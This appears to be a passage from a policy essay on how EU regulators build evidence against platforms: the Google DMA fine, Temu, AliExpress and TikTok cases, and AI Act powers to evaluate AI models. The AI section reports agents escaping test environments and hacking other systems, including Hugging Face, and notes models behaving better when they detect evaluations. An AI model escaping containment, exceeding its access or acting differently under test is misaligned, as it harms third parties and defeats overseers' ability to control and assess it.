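In March 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google favoured its own services in search results, which the DMA forbids. On 23 July 2026 it decided that Google did, and fined it €460 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results at the top of the page or with better visuals and filters. In a separate decision that day, the Commission fined Google €430 million for restrictions on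 app developers.

The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), describes Google's results pages and then applies the law to them. The Commission did not need to know how the ranking algorithm worked, because anyone who searches for a hotel can see Google favouring its own service. The difficult questions were legal, such as whether a box of hotel prices is a separate service or just part of a search engine. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* counts nine favoured services, including a solitaire game, in the 153-page decision.

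The DMA also requires companies to demonstrate that they comply. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, argues that a company must now be able to prove its ranking is fair, which would make records of its settings and experiments potential evidence. Under this rule, a regulator can ask the company to explain a result that looks unfair, whereas a researcher has to show the bias from outside.

The case still took 28 months. In March 2026 ACT's *Open Letter DMA Two Years of Non Compliance Investigation* (2026) complained that the Commission was about a year past the DMA's 12-month benchmark. Google had 60 days from the decision to comply and had begun testing new layouts, but CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) said it remained unclear how compliance would work in practice. Repeating the same searches would be a simple way to check the old results page, but this would be harder to do with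 the AI-written answers Google now shows, which may favour a service simply by mentioning it.

| Case | Evidence of behaviour | Time since opening | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Test purchases, customs data | 19 months to the fine | €200 million fine, action plan under way |
| AliExpress | Tests of what the site promoted | 28 months to the fine | €550 million fine |
| TikTok's feed | About 20,000 videos, internal data | 33 months to the findings | Preliminary findings |
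| Google Search | Layout of results pages | 28 months to the fine | €460 million fine, order to change |

*Four cases compared by their evidence. The months run from the opening of formal proceedings.*

### What independent findings contribute

None of these cases seems to rest mainly on a study by outside researchers, but outsiders can provide leads. For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its partners ran TikTok accounts that simulated 13-year-old users. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts interested in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful. Three months later, the Commission opened its case, which covered rabbit holes from the start. How far the report influenced that decision is not public.

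Published tests can also affect what counts as diligence. The Commission criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, including public reports and tests. A platform that leaves a credible published audit out of its next risk assessment may therefore be breaking the law, even if the regulator never uses the audit as evidence of another breach. Researchers can strengthen this effect by naming the platform and the risk precisely and sending the company the results, so that it cannot claim ignorance.

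### Evaluating AI models

The Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to establish compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

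The first cases may open soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

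The same article says that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. An agent's escape during a test of an unreleased model would seem to fall under this exemption. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that arise from development as well as from use. The developers could reply that an accidental escape is not a real-world test and that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market. Their argument would be weaker for any released model involved in the test. No court has ruled on these arguments.

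Even with full access, testing the model may not produce the best evidence. A model can behave better than usual when it detects an evaluation, and the version tested may differ from the one that escaped. The Commission might find it easier to use dated documents to prove that a developer reported a serious incident late or skipped a risk assessment it had promised.

California has taken a different route by suing OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). METR's report can help establish what the agents did, but it did not cover the safeguards, and whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew before July. California will need evidence of OpenAI's internal warnings, earlier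 test results and decisions about isolation. It can seek this through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff.

### What permanent testing would add

Most of the evidence in these cases comes from tests designed for a single investigation. If a regulator ran the same tests continuously, it could see when a platform changed its algorithm and whether the change came just after an investigation began. It could also start a case sooner. The officials in the TikTok case said they had spent two and a half years developing their tools, and investigators should be able to reuse some of those tools in the next case about a feed.

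Permanent testing would be most useful for checking remedies. If TikTok agreed to stop using viewing time, the regulator could create pairs of accounts that never like, follow or search for anything, and that differ only in that one watches dieting videos to the end and the other skips them. If viewing time no longer counts, the pairs' later feeds should differ no more than those of identical control accounts. The regulator would also need to run this test before the change, to confirm that it can detect the effect of viewing time. For Temu, it could repeat the test purchases every few months, choosing products by the same method each time.

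The most obvious objection to regulators running their own tests is cost. They need phones, network addresses and constant repairs to run realistic accounts, and laboratories to examine test purchases. But the DSA already lets the Commission charge very large platforms an annual fee for supervision, so taxpayers need not pay for tests of these companies. Several regulators could also share a set of tools, although they would still have to adapt it to each platform and language.

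Platforms might also learn to recognise the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced their pollution only while the tests were running. Independent measurements on the road exposed the difference. A platform could show a regulator's test accounts less harmful content than it shows ordinary users. It would help to change the accounts often and compare their feeds with records from volunteers. The risk of such evasion is a good reason for regulators to support independent research, even if their own tests are excellent.

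Some people will object to a government monitoring what its citizens see online. Simulated users reduce this concern because they are not real people, and test purchases hardly raise it. Permanent panels of real users are more worrying, and would be better run by a university or statistics office than by a body that can impose fines. Even simulated users do not remove the concern about government control of speech. The TikTok case is about legal videos, and a government that can demand less repetition of sad videos might later demand less repetition of videos that criticise it. Rules about signals, such as viewing time, are harder to misuse in this way than rules about subjects.

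Governments can also put pressure on the regulator. After the Google fines, a White House spokesperson called European fines on American technology companies a form of "extortion", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). A regular schedule of tests would make it harder to drop an awkward investigation quietly, but only if the results were public. ECAT is part of the Commission, which also decides on fines and negotiates trade with the United States. An independent testing body that published its results after a fixed delay would let outsiders see when the Commission had strong evidence and chose not to act.
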